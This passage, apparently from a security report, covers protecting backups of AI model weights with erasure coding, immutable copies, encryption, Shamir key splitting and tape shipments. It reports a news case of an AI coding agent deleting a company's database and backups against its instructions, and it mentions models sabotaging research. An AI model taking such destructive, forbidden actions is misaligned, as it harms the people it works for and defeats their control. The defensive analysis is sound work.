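Suppose each fragment has its own drive, and each drive independently has a 1 percent chance of having failed when the developer needs it. The chance of losing five or more of the 14 fragments is about 1 in 5 million. If the developer instead cuts the checkpoint into ten pieces and puts three copies of each on separate drives, the chance of losing all three copies of some piece is about 1 in 100,000. The erasure code therefore makes losing the checkpoint roughly 50 times less likely and uses less than half the space.

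Erasure coding makes repair slower. To replace one lost 1.4 TB fragment, the system has to read ten others, or 14 TB in all. It also doesn't encrypt the data. In the usual arrangement, the ten data fragments are plain pieces of the checkpoint, so a thief who takes a drive holding one of them has a tenth of the checkpoint.

The technique also works in memory. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes a system that spreads redundant fragments across the memory of several machines. The survey still recommends also using persistent storage, because memory may not keep data safe for long.

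### Spreading the fragments over fire compartments

Drives in the same room do not fail independently, because one fire can destroy them all. A *fire compartment* is a part of a building whose walls, floors and doors can hold back a fire, often for one or two hours. The developer can split 14 fragments among four compartments as 4, 4, 3 and 3. If a fire destroys a compartment with four fragments, the remaining ten are exactly enough to recover the checkpoint.

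That leaves no margin, because the checkpoint is lost if one more drive is already dead or fails before the system has made new fragments. A fifth parity fragment takes another 1.4 TB, but with 15 fragments placed 4, 4, 4 and 3, the developer can lose any one compartment and one more drive. Losing two compartments would destroy the checkpoint in both layouts. Three full copies in three compartments would survive that loss, because any one copy is enough.

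| Layout | Space | Drives it can always lose | Compartments it can always lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4 fragments in four compartments | 19.6 TB | 4 | 1 |
| 10 + 5 fragments in four compartments | 21 TB | 5 | 1, plus one drive |
| Three full copies in three compartments | 42 TB | 2 | 2 |

Unless someone configures storage software with the locations of the fire walls, it may spread fragments over different machines but still put six of them in one room. The share of fragments in each compartment also matters, because a 10 + 4 code can lose at most 29 percent of them. With an even spread, that code would not have saved OVHcloud's Strasbourg archive, which lost 32 percent of its storage.

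### What can destroy every compartment

Fire walls separate rooms, but the rooms usually share other things:

- **Power:** if the supply and its batteries fail, every copy in memory disappears at once. Copies on disk normally survive, but nobody can read them until the power returns.
- **Cooling:** a fault can force the operator to switch everything off, or damage drives in several rooms if the operator is slow.
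- **Fire suppression:** water can run down to the floors below. Extinguishing gas is safer for electronics, but its release can be loud enough to damage spinning hard drives, so one system that floods several rooms can hit several compartments.

A developer can give each compartment its own supply lines, cooling and fire suppression, and should check that cable openings in the fire walls are sealed. Batteries should go in a compartment that holds no fragments.

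These measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it. A building-wide fire can burn for longer than the walls can withstand, as the disasters described earlier show. Even a smaller fire may keep staff from reaching intact drives for weeks. An attack on the site, or a seizure by a government or creditor, can also take every copy at once, however many compartments they are stored in.

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues bans direct network links between enclaves, so a single storage system cannot span two sites.

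### Ransomware and deliberate deletion

Fire compartments don't protect copies from someone who can log in to the storage system. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. An egress limit does almost nothing to stop it, because the attacker can encrypt the files without moving them. An attacker who only wants to destroy the model needs to send out even less data.

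Ransomware attackers often go for the backups before they encrypt anything, because a victim who can restore everything has much less reason to pay. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) analyses attacks from 2025 that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, helped investigate. In one, the intruder got into the victim's backup server and deleted backup volumes before starting the encryption. In about 43 percent of the attacks, up from 29 percent in 2024, the intruders targeted the systems that run virtual machines, which often give control over many servers at once. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) calls the wider pattern "recovery denial" and includes attacks on identity services, the systems that control who can log in.

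Surveys suggest that attacks on backups are close to universal, but most of the sponsors sell protection against them:

- Sophos, a security company, surveyed almost 3,000 IT and security staff whose organisations had suffered an attack in 2023. TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are increasingly targeting backups* reports that 94 percent said the attackers had gone for their backups, and that 57 percent of the attempts succeeded.
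- Object First, which sells backup storage, sponsored a survey that put the share of victims with targeted backups at 96 percent, according to Digitalisation World's *Immutable backup storage plus zero trust*.
- Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers 2,158 organisations hit in the past year. Among those whose data the attackers had encrypted, 66 percent used backups to recover, up from 54 percent the year before, and 48 percent paid.
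- Veeam, another backup vendor, commissioned a 2026 survey in which 90 percent were confident of recovering but only 28 percent recovered fully, as Compare the Cloud reports.

The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, since they depend on what victims noticed and remembered. Mandiant's investigators, who work from the evidence in each case, also found that attackers often disabled or deleted backups. The organisations in Sophos' 2026 survey had 100 to 5,000 employees, and an AI developer's enclave should be harder to get into than their networks. But AI developers also face attackers who don't want money. Thiergart and colleagues warn that states may want to stop a rival from developing advanced AI, and that an AI model may try to sabotage research.

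### Copies that an intruder cannot delete

An *immutable copy* is one that nobody, including administrators, can change or delete before a set date. When it writes the copy, the storage system records that date, and it refuses any earlier request to delete the copy. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint government guidance from April 2024, recommends immutable backup storage for AI systems.

The lock is enforced in software, so it doesn't protect backups from an intruder who controls the hardware beneath it. Sadayappan and colleagues describe an attack on a backup cluster of nine machines. The intruders had access to a hardware management tool, which controls a machine even when its normal software isn't running. They used it to attach a disk image of another operating system, change the start-up order and restart the machines. The machines started from the intruders' image, which overwrote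 the backup system and made the data inaccessible. The developer should put such management tools on a separate network, or unplug them when nobody needs them. The developer should also protect the clock, because an intruder could move it forward until the lock expires.

Most checkpoints have to remain deletable, so the developer locks only some of them to make them immutable. A run that saves 14 TB every 19 minutes writes over 1,000 TB a day, which would fill storage the size of Lablup's in about two days. Locking one checkpoint a week for 30 days means keeping up to five locked checkpoints, which take up 98 TB with the 10 + 4 code. After an attack, the developer would have to repeat up to seven days of training, which would cost $14 million in compute in the earlier example. Locking one a day reduces that maximum cost to $2 million but takes about 590 TB of storage.

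The length of the lock matters because an intruder may go unnoticed for weeks. Cohesity (2026), a backup vendor, ran real malware in a laboratory and concluded that the most dangerous result was a backup job that finished normally but had saved encrypted or corrupted data. If backups keep saving bad data for longer than 30 days, every locked checkpoint may be bad. The developer can at least lock a few checkpoints for much longer than the rest, though finding altered weights is a separate problem, handled when testing the restore.

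Immutability also makes a model harder to delete. Under the same government guidance, organisations should be able to delete models and keys irretrievably when they have finished with them. A developer who locks a checkpoint for a year has to guard it for that long, even if they decide sooner that it should be deleted.

#### Separate administrators and delayed deletion

In about 85 percent of the attacks that Sadayappan and colleagues studied, the intruders moved between machines by remote desktop, using stolen accounts or ones they had created. If the backup store accepts the same accounts as the training cluster, an intruder who controls the cluster also controls the backups. The store needs its own accounts and login system, and the people who run training should not be able to administer it. The training cluster needs permission to add new checkpoints but not to delete old ones.

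In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to approve critical operations on protected models. Deleting a backup, shortening a lock and changing the clock should all count as critical. Two-person approval is awkward in a small team, particularly under RAND's advice that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. But deleting a backup does not require reading it, so some of the backup administrators can come from outside that group.

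Delayed deletion is a weaker but more convenient measure for checkpoints without a lock. A delete command hides the checkpoint at once but erases it only after, say, 14 days, and several people are notified in the meantime. This protects against accidental as well as malicious deletion. The delay has to be outside the control of the account that gives the command, or an intruder using that account will set it to zero.

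Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

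An AI coding agent deleted a startup's production database and its backups, which were on the same volume. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), the hosting company's interface let one command erase both without asking for confirmation, and the agent's access token had much broader permissions than the task needed. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Most of this comes from the company's founder, and some of it from the agent's explanation, which may be unreliable. TechYes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026) says the company eventually got the data back.

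Written instructions are not enough to protect backups when a developer's agents work near its checkpoints. The credentials given to agents, scripts and most staff should not allow them to delete backups.

#### Offline copies in the same building

The surest way to keep a network intruder from deleting a copy is to store the copy offline. The developer writes a checkpoint to drives or tapes inside the enclave, unplugs them and locks them in a fire-resistant safe in another compartment.

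An offline copy is vulnerable while someone is updating it, because an intruder can wait until the drives are connected and then erase them. Alternating between two sets of drives keeps one disconnected at all times, but requires 28 TB of drives for the full checkpoint. If the developer updates one set each week, the older set is up to two weeks old.

Drives in a safe are also easier to steal than drives in a running machine, since nothing stops working when they disappear. Opening the safe should require two people, and someone without access to the safe should regularly check the drives' serial numbers against a list.

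## Encrypting the copy and holding the keys elsewhere

Losing the site would destroy every copy inside the enclave, so at least one copy has to be stored elsewhere. The enclave's guards and outbound limit can't protect that copy, so encryption usually takes their place. Encryption turns the checkpoint into *ciphertext*, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM).

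### Two keys for each checkpoint

The normal procedure has five steps:

1. A random number generator inside the enclave produces a *data key* of 256 bits, or 32 bytes.
2. The encrypting machine uses this key to encrypt the checkpoint with a standard cipher such as AES-256. The ciphertext is as large as the checkpoint, so 14 TB in the illustration.
3. A second key, the *wrapping key*, encrypts the data key.
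4. The encrypting machine erases the unwrapped data key.
5. The ciphertext and the wrapped data key go to the off-site store, while the wrapping key stays somewhere else.

To restore the checkpoint, whoever holds the wrapping key unwraps the data key, which then decrypts the 14 TB.

With the second key, the developer has one small secret to guard, however many checkpoints there are, and can replace it without re-encrypting terabytes of data. In its December 2025 draft guidance on key management, NIST recommends using each key for only one purpose, partly to limit the damage if a key leaks. Using a new data key for each checkpoint also limits the damage, since someone who obtains the key for March's checkpoint still can't read April's.

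The wrapping key can't be kept only in the enclave, because a fire there would destroy both the original weights and the only means of decrypting the backup. It shouldn't be kept at the storage site either, because one break-in would then yield both the ciphertext and the key. The arrangement therefore needs at least three separate sites: the enclave, the storage site, and another place to keep the key.

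The HSM generates the wrapping key internally and can wrap or unwrap a data key sent to it without revealing the wrapping key. HSMs are too slow to encrypt terabytes, but here they only handle the 32-byte data keys. The developer needs at least two HSMs holding the same wrapping key at different sites, or some other way to recover it, because otherwise a single broken device could make every backup unreadable.

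### Detecting altered ciphertext

Encryption hides data but doesn't necessarily stop anyone from changing it. In some common ways of using AES, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted checkpoint, so someone at the storage site could alter weights without reading them. *Authenticated encryption* detects such changes. It uses the key to compute a short tag from the ciphertext, and at restore time the software recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the tags differ.

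AES-GCM, the most widely used form of authenticated encryption, can encrypt at most about 64 GB in one operation, so the software has to cut the checkpoint into pieces. At 64 MB per piece, 14 TB becomes about 219,000 pieces, and their 16-byte authentication tags add only 3.5 MB. The tags should cover each piece's position and the total number of pieces. Otherwise an attacker could reorder the pieces or remove some from the end, and every remaining tag would still be correct.

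Each piece also needs a different *nonce*, a number that the cipher combines with the key. Repeating a nonce under the same key can reveal parts of the data and let an attacker forge tags. If each checkpoint has a new data key, the software can number the pieces from zero and use those numbers as nonces.

A valid authentication tag shows only that the ciphertext hasn't changed since encryption. If the weights were corrupt before they were encrypted, the tag will still be valid.

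### Backups that the enclave cannot read

If the same key wraps and unwraps, an intruder in the enclave may be able to have the HSM unwrap the data keys of old backups. The developer can prevent this by using a *public key* that can only wrap data keys and a matching *private key* that unwraps them. An HSM outside the enclave generates the pair, and only the public key goes into the enclave. Once the encrypting machine has erased the data key for a new backup, nobody inside the enclave can read that backup.

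NIST's draft lists two ways of using public keys to protect stored keys. In the older one, the public key encrypts the data key directly. In *key encapsulation*, the public key and fresh randomness produce a secret and a small message. The secret encrypts the data key, and the holder of the private key can recover the secret from the message.

The developer must encrypt each backup with the right public key, although that key doesn't have to be secret. An intruder who replaces it with their own could read every later backup. The developer couldn't read those backups and might not notice until the first attempt to restore one. Before each backup, two people should compare a short fingerprint of the key with a printed record.

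Anyone with the public key can encrypt false weights into a well-formed backup with correct authentication tags. The developer should therefore sign each backup with a separate key. The signature should also cover the checkpoint's name and training step, so that nobody can pass off an old backup as the latest one.

### A key fits through any outbound limit

Keys are so small that an outbound limit barely delays them:

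| Outbound limit | 14 TB checkpoint | 32-byte data key |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB a day (illustrative) | 140 days | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 50 GB a month (RAND, SL5) | about 23 years | 2 milliseconds |
| 5% of weight size a year (RAND, SL4 example) | 140 years | 10 milliseconds |

The key is 64 characters long when written out, so any limit on outbound data that still lets the model answer users would let the key through. An insider could also copy it onto paper.

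The outbound limit protects a checkpoint by forcing a thief to get terabytes past it. Once the developer has sent an encrypted backup off-site, a thief can instead copy the ciphertext from the storage site and steal the 32-byte key. These thefts can happen in either order, so a thief who copies the ciphertext today can wait years for the key. The limit still protects later models and anything the developer has not backed up, but the safety of this checkpoint now depends on *key custody*, meaning who holds the keys, where, and how many people must act together to use them.

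Encryption also doesn't make it safe to exempt backups from the cap. A rule that lets encrypted traffic through would also let through weights that a thief has encrypted with their own key. The cap only counts bytes, and inspecting the contents would not distinguish the stolen weights from an authorised backup, because both look like random data.

A better design puts the encryption at the boundary. A dedicated device encrypts everything the enclave sends for backup, using the developer's public key, and only its output can go onto the outgoing drives. An intruder can still push extra data through, but only the developer's private key can decrypt what comes out. The drives are then no more useful to the intruder than the official backup, provided the device is sound.

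### If the encrypting system is compromised

NIST points out that when the cipher and key size are good, attackers may find it easier to break into a system than to break the encryption. The encrypting machine is an obvious target because it handles both the weights and the data key. An intruder who controls it can copy the key. They can also make it use a key they already know, so they don't need to send anything out. In either case, the backup would look normal and restore correctly.

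Developers have three common replies to this problem, and each leaves something exposed.

#### Keys that cannot be exported

A hardware security module (HSM) can keep an intruder from copying the wrapping key, but the data key is usually still in the encrypting machine's memory during the backup. An intruder on that machine gets the key to that checkpoint, but not to older ones if the private key is elsewhere. If an HSM can unwrap keys, an intruder who can send it commands can decrypt data keys without extracting the private key, so it should normally be offline and require several people to approve each use.

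The developer can also do all of the encryption inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that the data key is never in an ordinary computer's memory. An intruder elsewhere in the enclave then sees the weights but not the key, and must still move terabytes past the outbound cap to steal them. The device itself remains a risk, because its firmware may contain a mistake or a deliberate back door.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes a similar requirement for the AI chips themselves, which must store their keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't read. It leaves the choice of cryptography for drives taken out of the enclave to other frameworks and the developer's own policies.

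#### Two layers from different suppliers

A US National Security Agency (NSA) programme lets government bodies protect classified information with commercial products if they use two layers of encryption. An NSA checklist for stored data, written for version 5.0 of the rules, specifies AES-256 for information up to Top Secret. In one design, software encrypts individual files and a second product encrypts the whole disk. According to NSA's *Capability Packages*, version 5.1.0 of March 2026 adds a design in which both layers are full-disk encryption software.

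Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to network links between facilities, requiring at least two encryptors in series from different suppliers. The reasoning also applies to backup drives, though they don't extend the requirement to them. If each product independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000.

The real figure is probably worse, because products from different suppliers may share a software library, a chip or a random number generator. Two layers of AES also give little protection against a fundamental weakness in AES.

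If both layers of encryption run on the same machine, an intruder there has to steal 64 bytes of keys instead of 32, which is no harder. The layers therefore have to run on separate machines with separate administrators. The first machine encrypts the weights, and the second receives only the ciphertext and encrypts it again. A thief who controls one machine still lacks the other's key. The developer then has to keep both keys safe, because losing either one makes the backup unrecoverable.

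#### Separate custodians

The developer can also divide control of the private key among several people, so that bribing or threatening one administrator is not enough to open a backup. This does not protect the data key while the backup is being made, because the encrypting machine holds the whole key. The data key is exposed again during a restore, but the developer can release it only after verifying what software the receiving hardware is running.

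Putting the two layers on separate systems gives the best protection against a compromised encryptor, since a thief has to break into both. Keeping the encryptor off when nobody needs it also helps. Encrypting 14 TB at 5 GB per second takes about 47 minutes, and a data key is exposed during that time. This happens 52 times a year with weekly backups, but only once for a finished model.

### Splitting the key among custodians

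In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) notes that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure option, but a single accident there can destroy it. Extra copies protect against accidents but give thieves more places to look. He therefore divides the key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it, while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Padlocks could do the same job, but they would be inconvenient. A safe that any three of five people can open, but no two can, needs ten padlocks and six keys per person. For any six of eleven people, Shamir gives 462 padlocks and 252 keys per person.

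Like the erasure code described earlier, his method stores points on a curve. Three points fix a parabola, so a scheme that needs three shares hides the secret in one:

q(x) = secret + a·x + b·x²

Here a and b are random numbers, and the five shares are the values of q at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With a secret of 7, a = 4, b = 2 and the prime 17, the shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. The holders of the first three shares can calculate

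3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 3 = 24

and 24 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, which is the secret.

Two holders can't narrow down the secret. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one parabola passes through their two points, so all 17 remain equally likely and more computing power doesn't help. A real scheme uses a much larger prime, or splits the key into short blocks and shares each one separately.

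The erasure code uses all of the curve's coefficients for data. Shamir's method puts the secret in one coefficient and fills the others with random numbers, so someone with too few shares learns nothing about the secret.

#### How many custodians

Suppose each custodian is unavailable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three of five shares needed, recovery fails when three or more custodians are unavailable:

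10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent

A single holder fails 5 percent of the time. If a thief also has an independent 1 percent chance of obtaining what each custodian holds, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Recovery fails | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 1% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
| Three shares, all needed | 14% | 0.0001% |
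| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.001% |

Splitting the decryption key into five shares, any three of which can recover it, protects better against theft and makes recovery more reliable than giving the whole key to one holder. Requiring all five shares gives the best protection against theft, but makes recovery less reliable than with one holder.

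The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of professional cryptographers, used the all-or-nothing arrangement for its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee "irretrievably lost" his private key, which made it impossible to decrypt the result, according to the association's announcement (reposted in Gutmann, 2025, *When your security is too secure*). The association had to nullify the vote (Schneier on Security, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It has since decided to require only two of the three keys and to give key holders a written procedure (heise online, *WTF*).

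The all-or-nothing rule was meant to stop two trustees from colluding. According to heise online, the cryptographers apparently considered this a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. The case shows that expertise isn't enough to prevent key loss, though one case can't show how often organisations lose keys. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but a developer whose building has burned down and who can't open the only backup would have to retrain the model.

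The 0.12 percent figure holds only if custodians are unavailable for unrelated reasons. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a single event, such as an earthquake or a court order, makes three of them unavailable, recovery fails about 1.1 percent of the time. No three custodians should work in the same building, and preferably no three should be in the same country. Few of them should work at the primary site, because the disaster that makes the backup necessary could injure them or destroy their shares.

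Availability also depends on the deadline. The illustrative recovery time for a released model is two days, so a custodian who needs three days to reach their safe counts as unavailable.

When a custodian leaves, the developer can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing new random numbers. Shares from different issues don't combine, so a thief who stole two old shares gains nothing from stealing a new one. Any three old shares can still recover the secret, so the custodians have to destroy theirs.

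A custodian might also return a wrong share, by mistake or on purpose. The basic scheme would then produce a wrong key without warning, but authenticated encryption reveals the error because the tags don't match. With all five shares, there are only ten groups of three to try.

### Splitting the data among sites

Splitting the key still leaves all the ciphertext in one place, where one fire can destroy it. The developer could instead apply Shamir's method to the checkpoint itself and send a share to each of five sites. Any three shares would be enough to rebuild the checkpoint, and two would reveal nothing about it, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. But each share is as large as the secret, so every site would have to store 14 TB. The method would also need 28 TB of random numbers, two for every number in the checkpoint. Software usually generates these from a short random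 seed, in which case the checkpoint would be secret only from attackers without enough computing power to break the generator.

Krawczyk, in *Secret Sharing Made Short*, proposed a much smaller version in 1993:

1. Encrypt the data with a random key.
2. Use an erasure code to divide the ciphertext into five fragments, any three of which rebuild it.
3. Use Shamir's method to divide the key into five shares, any three of which recover it.
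4. Give each site one fragment and one key share.

Each fragment is a third of the ciphertext, or about 4.7 TB, and the key share adds only about 32 bytes. Two sites together have an incomplete ciphertext and no information about the key. Krawczyk proves that anyone who could learn something from what two sites hold could also break the cipher, so the scheme is as secure as the encryption it uses.

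| Arrangement | Each site stores | Total outside | Sites it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encrypted copy, key split among custodians | 14 TB | 14 TB | 0 |
| Krawczyk's scheme, three of five sites | 4.7 TB | 23 TB | 2 |
| Plain Shamir shares, three of five sites | 14 TB | 70 TB | 2 |

Dispersal also helps if the data key has leaked from a compromised encryptor. A thief who has the key needs to break into only one more place to get the whole checkpoint if it is stored as a single encrypted copy, but needs fragments from three sites if it is dispersed with Krawczyk's scheme. With many erasure codes, though, the key and a single fragment would give them a third of the checkpoint.

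In Krawczyk's scheme, a thief who breaks into three sites also gets the key, because the key shares are stored with the fragments. A developer can instead give the shares to separate custodians, so that the thief has to reach three of them as well as three sites.

The fragments are still subject to the outbound limit. At 100 GB a day, sending all 23 TB would take 233 days, compared with 140 for a single copy, so the fragments would have to leave on physical media. Using five sites also requires five contracts, five sets of guards and five deliveries for each backup. That seems excessive for a weekly copy of the training state, but it could be reasonable for a released model that needs only one set of deliveries. Its 2 TB of weights would take up about 0.67 TB at each site.

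### Stored ciphertext and future attacks

A thief who can't decrypt the copy today can keep it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. The best-known threat is a large quantum computer. According to NIST's draft, such machines are projected to break RSA and the common elliptic-curve methods, the older public-key systems that many products still use to wrap keys.

AES-256 is much less vulnerable to quantum computers than RSA. The best known general quantum attack would reduce the search from 2²⁵⁶ possible keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still far out of reach. But a checkpoint encrypted with AES-256 is no safer than the wrapping around its data key. If the data key is wrapped with RSA and stored on the same drive as the ciphertext, a thief with a quantum computer that can break RSA can recover the key and decrypt the checkpoint without attacking AES.

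The developer therefore needs a quantum-resistant way to wrap the data key. NIST has published final standards for a key-encapsulation method that can do this, FIPS 203, and for two digital signature methods, FIPS 204 and 205. It is still revising its guidance on using them. The draft guidance on key management now includes all three standards and treats keys for storage separately from keys for communication (Barker and Barker, 2025). The new draft of the guidance on generating keys discusses key encapsulation (Silberg, 2026).

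For network links, NSA also accepts secret keys shared in advance as protection against quantum attacks. A developer could do the same for backups by carrying a symmetric wrapping key into the enclave by hand. This avoids public-key methods, but the enclave then holds a key that can open its old backups.

The newer methods have had less scrutiny than RSA. A cautious developer can combine FIPS 203 with an older method so that a thief has to break both. Doing this from the first backup is important because rewrapping the key later won't help if the thief already has a copy of the old wrapped key.

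How much to spend on protecting the encrypted copy depends on how long the weights will be worth stealing. Their commercial value may fall within a few years as better models appear, but a model that can help with weapons research could stay dangerous for much longer. Quantum-resistant key wrapping adds only a few kilobytes to each backup, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### Replacing and destroying keys

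Replacing a wrapping key takes little work. The custodians unwrap each data key and wrap it again with the new wrapping key, and a year of weekly checkpoints has less than 2 KB of data keys. Replacing a data key means decrypting and re-encrypting 14 TB. Doing this outside the enclave exposes the weights there, and doing it inside requires another shipment.

NIST accepts that keys for stored data often have longer lives. It distinguishes between how long a key may be used to encrypt data and how long it may be used to decrypt it. A backup's data key is used for encryption for less than an hour, but the developer has to keep it for as long as the backup might be needed. NIST also cautions that when people distribute keys by hand, changing them frequently can increase the risk of exposure. Carefully installing a new wrapping key pair each year is therefore probably safer than rushing a change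 every month.

Replacing a leaked data key doesn't protect copies already encrypted with it. If a thief has the key, the only remedy is to destroy the off-site ciphertext and hope that nobody has copied it.

Destroying a key is also a way to delete a backup. Without the data key, every copy of the ciphertext becomes unreadable, including copies on lost drives and immutable copies whose lock hasn't expired. This largely resolves the conflict between locking a checkpoint for a year and being able to get rid of it sooner, but only if the developer has planned for it:

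- Each checkpoint needs its own data key, and the wrapped data key shouldn't be stored with the ciphertext. If it is, and one private key opens every backup, the developer can only delete all of them at once. A separate key pair for each checkpoint also solves this.
- Every copy of the key has to go, including those in spare HSMs. With three of five shares needed, the key is unrecoverable once any three custodians have destroyed theirs and no complete copy remains.
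- Ordinary deletion may not be enough. NIST notes that erasing a key may require overwriting it several times, and that a key kept in memory for a long time can leave a lasting trace in the hardware.

The developer can't prove that a key is gone, because someone may have copied it earlier. For a model that must not survive, it is safer to destroy the drives as well.

An attacker can use the same method to ruin the backups, erasing the wrapping key without reaching the storage site. Destroying a key should therefore require at least as many approvals as deleting a checkpoint. With five shares, any three custodians acting together can also make every backup unreadable. RAND's SL5 advice to make keys irrecoverable does not suit a backup, whose purpose is recovery, so the developer should protect the keys against loss as carefully as against theft.

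## Carrying the copy out on physical media

Encrypting the backup makes it safer to store elsewhere but doesn't shrink it, so the developer still has to move 14 TB out of the enclave. The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the outbound cap. It doesn't give a reason for choosing media over a faster link, but the rest of the draft suggests two.

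There are two reasons to carry the copy out on physical media. The first is that the cap on outbound transfer can stay as it is, with no fast link for a remote intruder to use. A tape leaves only when someone carries it out, which can be rare and witnessed. The second is that Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure anyone can secure a long-distance link against a hostile state, even with several encryptors in series, and the draft lists this as an open question.

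### The objection that this is still bulk removal

A critic could reply that the developer has blocked terabytes at the network boundary only to let them out through the door. This is true, and it weakens the guarantee that the cap provides. With the cap alone, nobody can have taken more than the cap allows. Once media can leave, the most that can have left is

outbound limit × days + number of cartridges × capacity of each

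In a week when one 18 TB tape cartridge is sent out, 0.7 TB can leave over the network and 18 TB on the tape. The 2 TB of weights are too large for the network allowance, but the whole checkpoint fits on the cartridge. The developer therefore has to be certain how many cartridges went out and what was on them.

Monitoring shipments of physical media is easier than watching a fast link. A weekly backup requires 52 shipments a year, each with a known time, named people and a numbered cartridge. A remote intruder can't take the cartridge without help from somebody in the building. But the cartridge is small, and a thief who gets it has the whole encrypted model, with no slow transfer for anyone to notice.

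The advantage also depends on shipments staying rare. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative idea of training one model at several sites and exchanging updates on physical media every day. Guards who saw drives leave every day would probably check each one less closely.

Shipping physical media is still the better exception to the transfer restriction, mainly because an attacker who can't reach the building can't exploit it. It protects much less against an insider who takes part in the shipments, since that person has a legitimate reason to carry the model out.

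### Tape, hard disks or solid-state drives

Most organisations that store backups on tape use LTO, a format that several manufacturers share. An LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 TB, and LTO-10 comes in 30 TB and 40 TB versions. IBM lists the same top speed for all three, 400 MB per second. At that speed the illustrative checkpoint takes

14,000,000 MB ÷ 400 MB per second = 35,000 seconds, or about 9.7 hours

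and fits on one LTO-9 cartridge with 4 TB to spare. The 2 TB of weights take 83 minutes. LTO-10 saves no time, because, as Blocks and Files' *Latest generation LTO-10 tape arrives at Spectra Logic* points out, it is the first generation that is no faster than the one before. It becomes useful when a checkpoint outgrows 18 TB, which happens at about 1.3 trillion parameters.

Manufacturers also advertise compressed capacities. The LTO Program's *LTO-10® TECHNOLOGY*, for example, lists 100 TB for the 40 TB cartridge. These capacities don't apply here because encrypted data looks random and won't compress.

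The figures for disks and solid-state drives below are typical of large data-centre models, and individual products differ.

| Medium | Capacity | Time to write 14 TB | Shelf life without power | Size in mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTO-9 tape | 18 TB | 9.7 hours | up to about 30 years | 102 × 105 × 22 |
| LTO-10 tape | 30 or 40 TB | 9.7 hours | up to about 30 years | 102 × 105 × 22 |
| Hard disk | over 30 TB | 14 hours or more | a few years, with regular checks | 147 × 102 × 26 |
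| Solid-state drive | over 120 TB | about 80 minutes | months to years | 100 × 70 × 15 |

Solid-state drives are the fastest, but they store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The usual industry test for data-centre models only requires a fully worn drive to keep its data for three months without power at 40 °C. A new drive keeps its data much longer but is still a poor choice for years of untouched storage in a vault. Hard disks have moving parts that can stick after long storage.

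Tape lasts longest, but reading it requires a working drive. Blocks and Files reports that earlier LTO drives could read cartridges from at least one previous generation, but LTO-10 drives can't. A developer with a backup on LTO-9 therefore also has to keep at least two LTO-9 drives away from the primary site.

Tape's slow read speed helps protect against theft. Someone who has the cartridge for an hour can't copy 14 TB from it before putting it back. Copying the same amount from a solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second takes 33 minutes, and the thief could then return the drive so that nothing is missing.

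All of these media are easy to hide. The 40 TB cartridge in Fujifilm's *LTO 10 40 TB Tape Spec Sheet* (2026) is 10 cm square and 2 cm thick, so it fits in a coat pocket. A thief could also use a different medium from the developer's. Memory cards smaller than a fingernail now hold up to 2 TB, roughly the size of the illustrative weights. If the developer backs up to tape, it can remove or block every port in the enclave that could write to such a card.

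LTO-9 tape seems the best choice for most backups of this kind. A tape cartridge has only a small memory chip, whereas a hard disk or solid-state drive contains its own small computer, which an attacker could reprogram before the drive returns to the enclave.

### Approving and writing the copy

Existing rules for media focus more on accountability than on backups. NIST's control on media transport, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, requires organisations to protect media outside controlled areas, stay accountable for them, document the transport, and let only authorised people take part. The steps below are one way to apply this control to a model.

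Two people authorise the transfer by approving a written request that names the checkpoint, the cartridge's serial number, the destination and the date for destroying the copy. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least one of the two to be a custodian of the weights, with the highest of five levels of vetting. NIST suggests rotating such duties so that the same two people don't always work together, which makes collusion harder.

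The most likely failure is that approvers stop checking requests after seeing dozens of identical ones. The records will then show approvals made within seconds and no refusals. A security team can test for this by occasionally submitting a request with a wrong serial number.

A dedicated station inside the enclave writes the copy to tape and has the only working tape drives. It receives ciphertext from the encrypting device and never handles readable weights. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, advises against using rewriteable media for transfers between systems of different classifications. It recommends write-once discs, partly because an auditor can then check each transfer as a single event. A disc is far too small for a checkpoint, but LTO tape cartridges also come in a write-once version.

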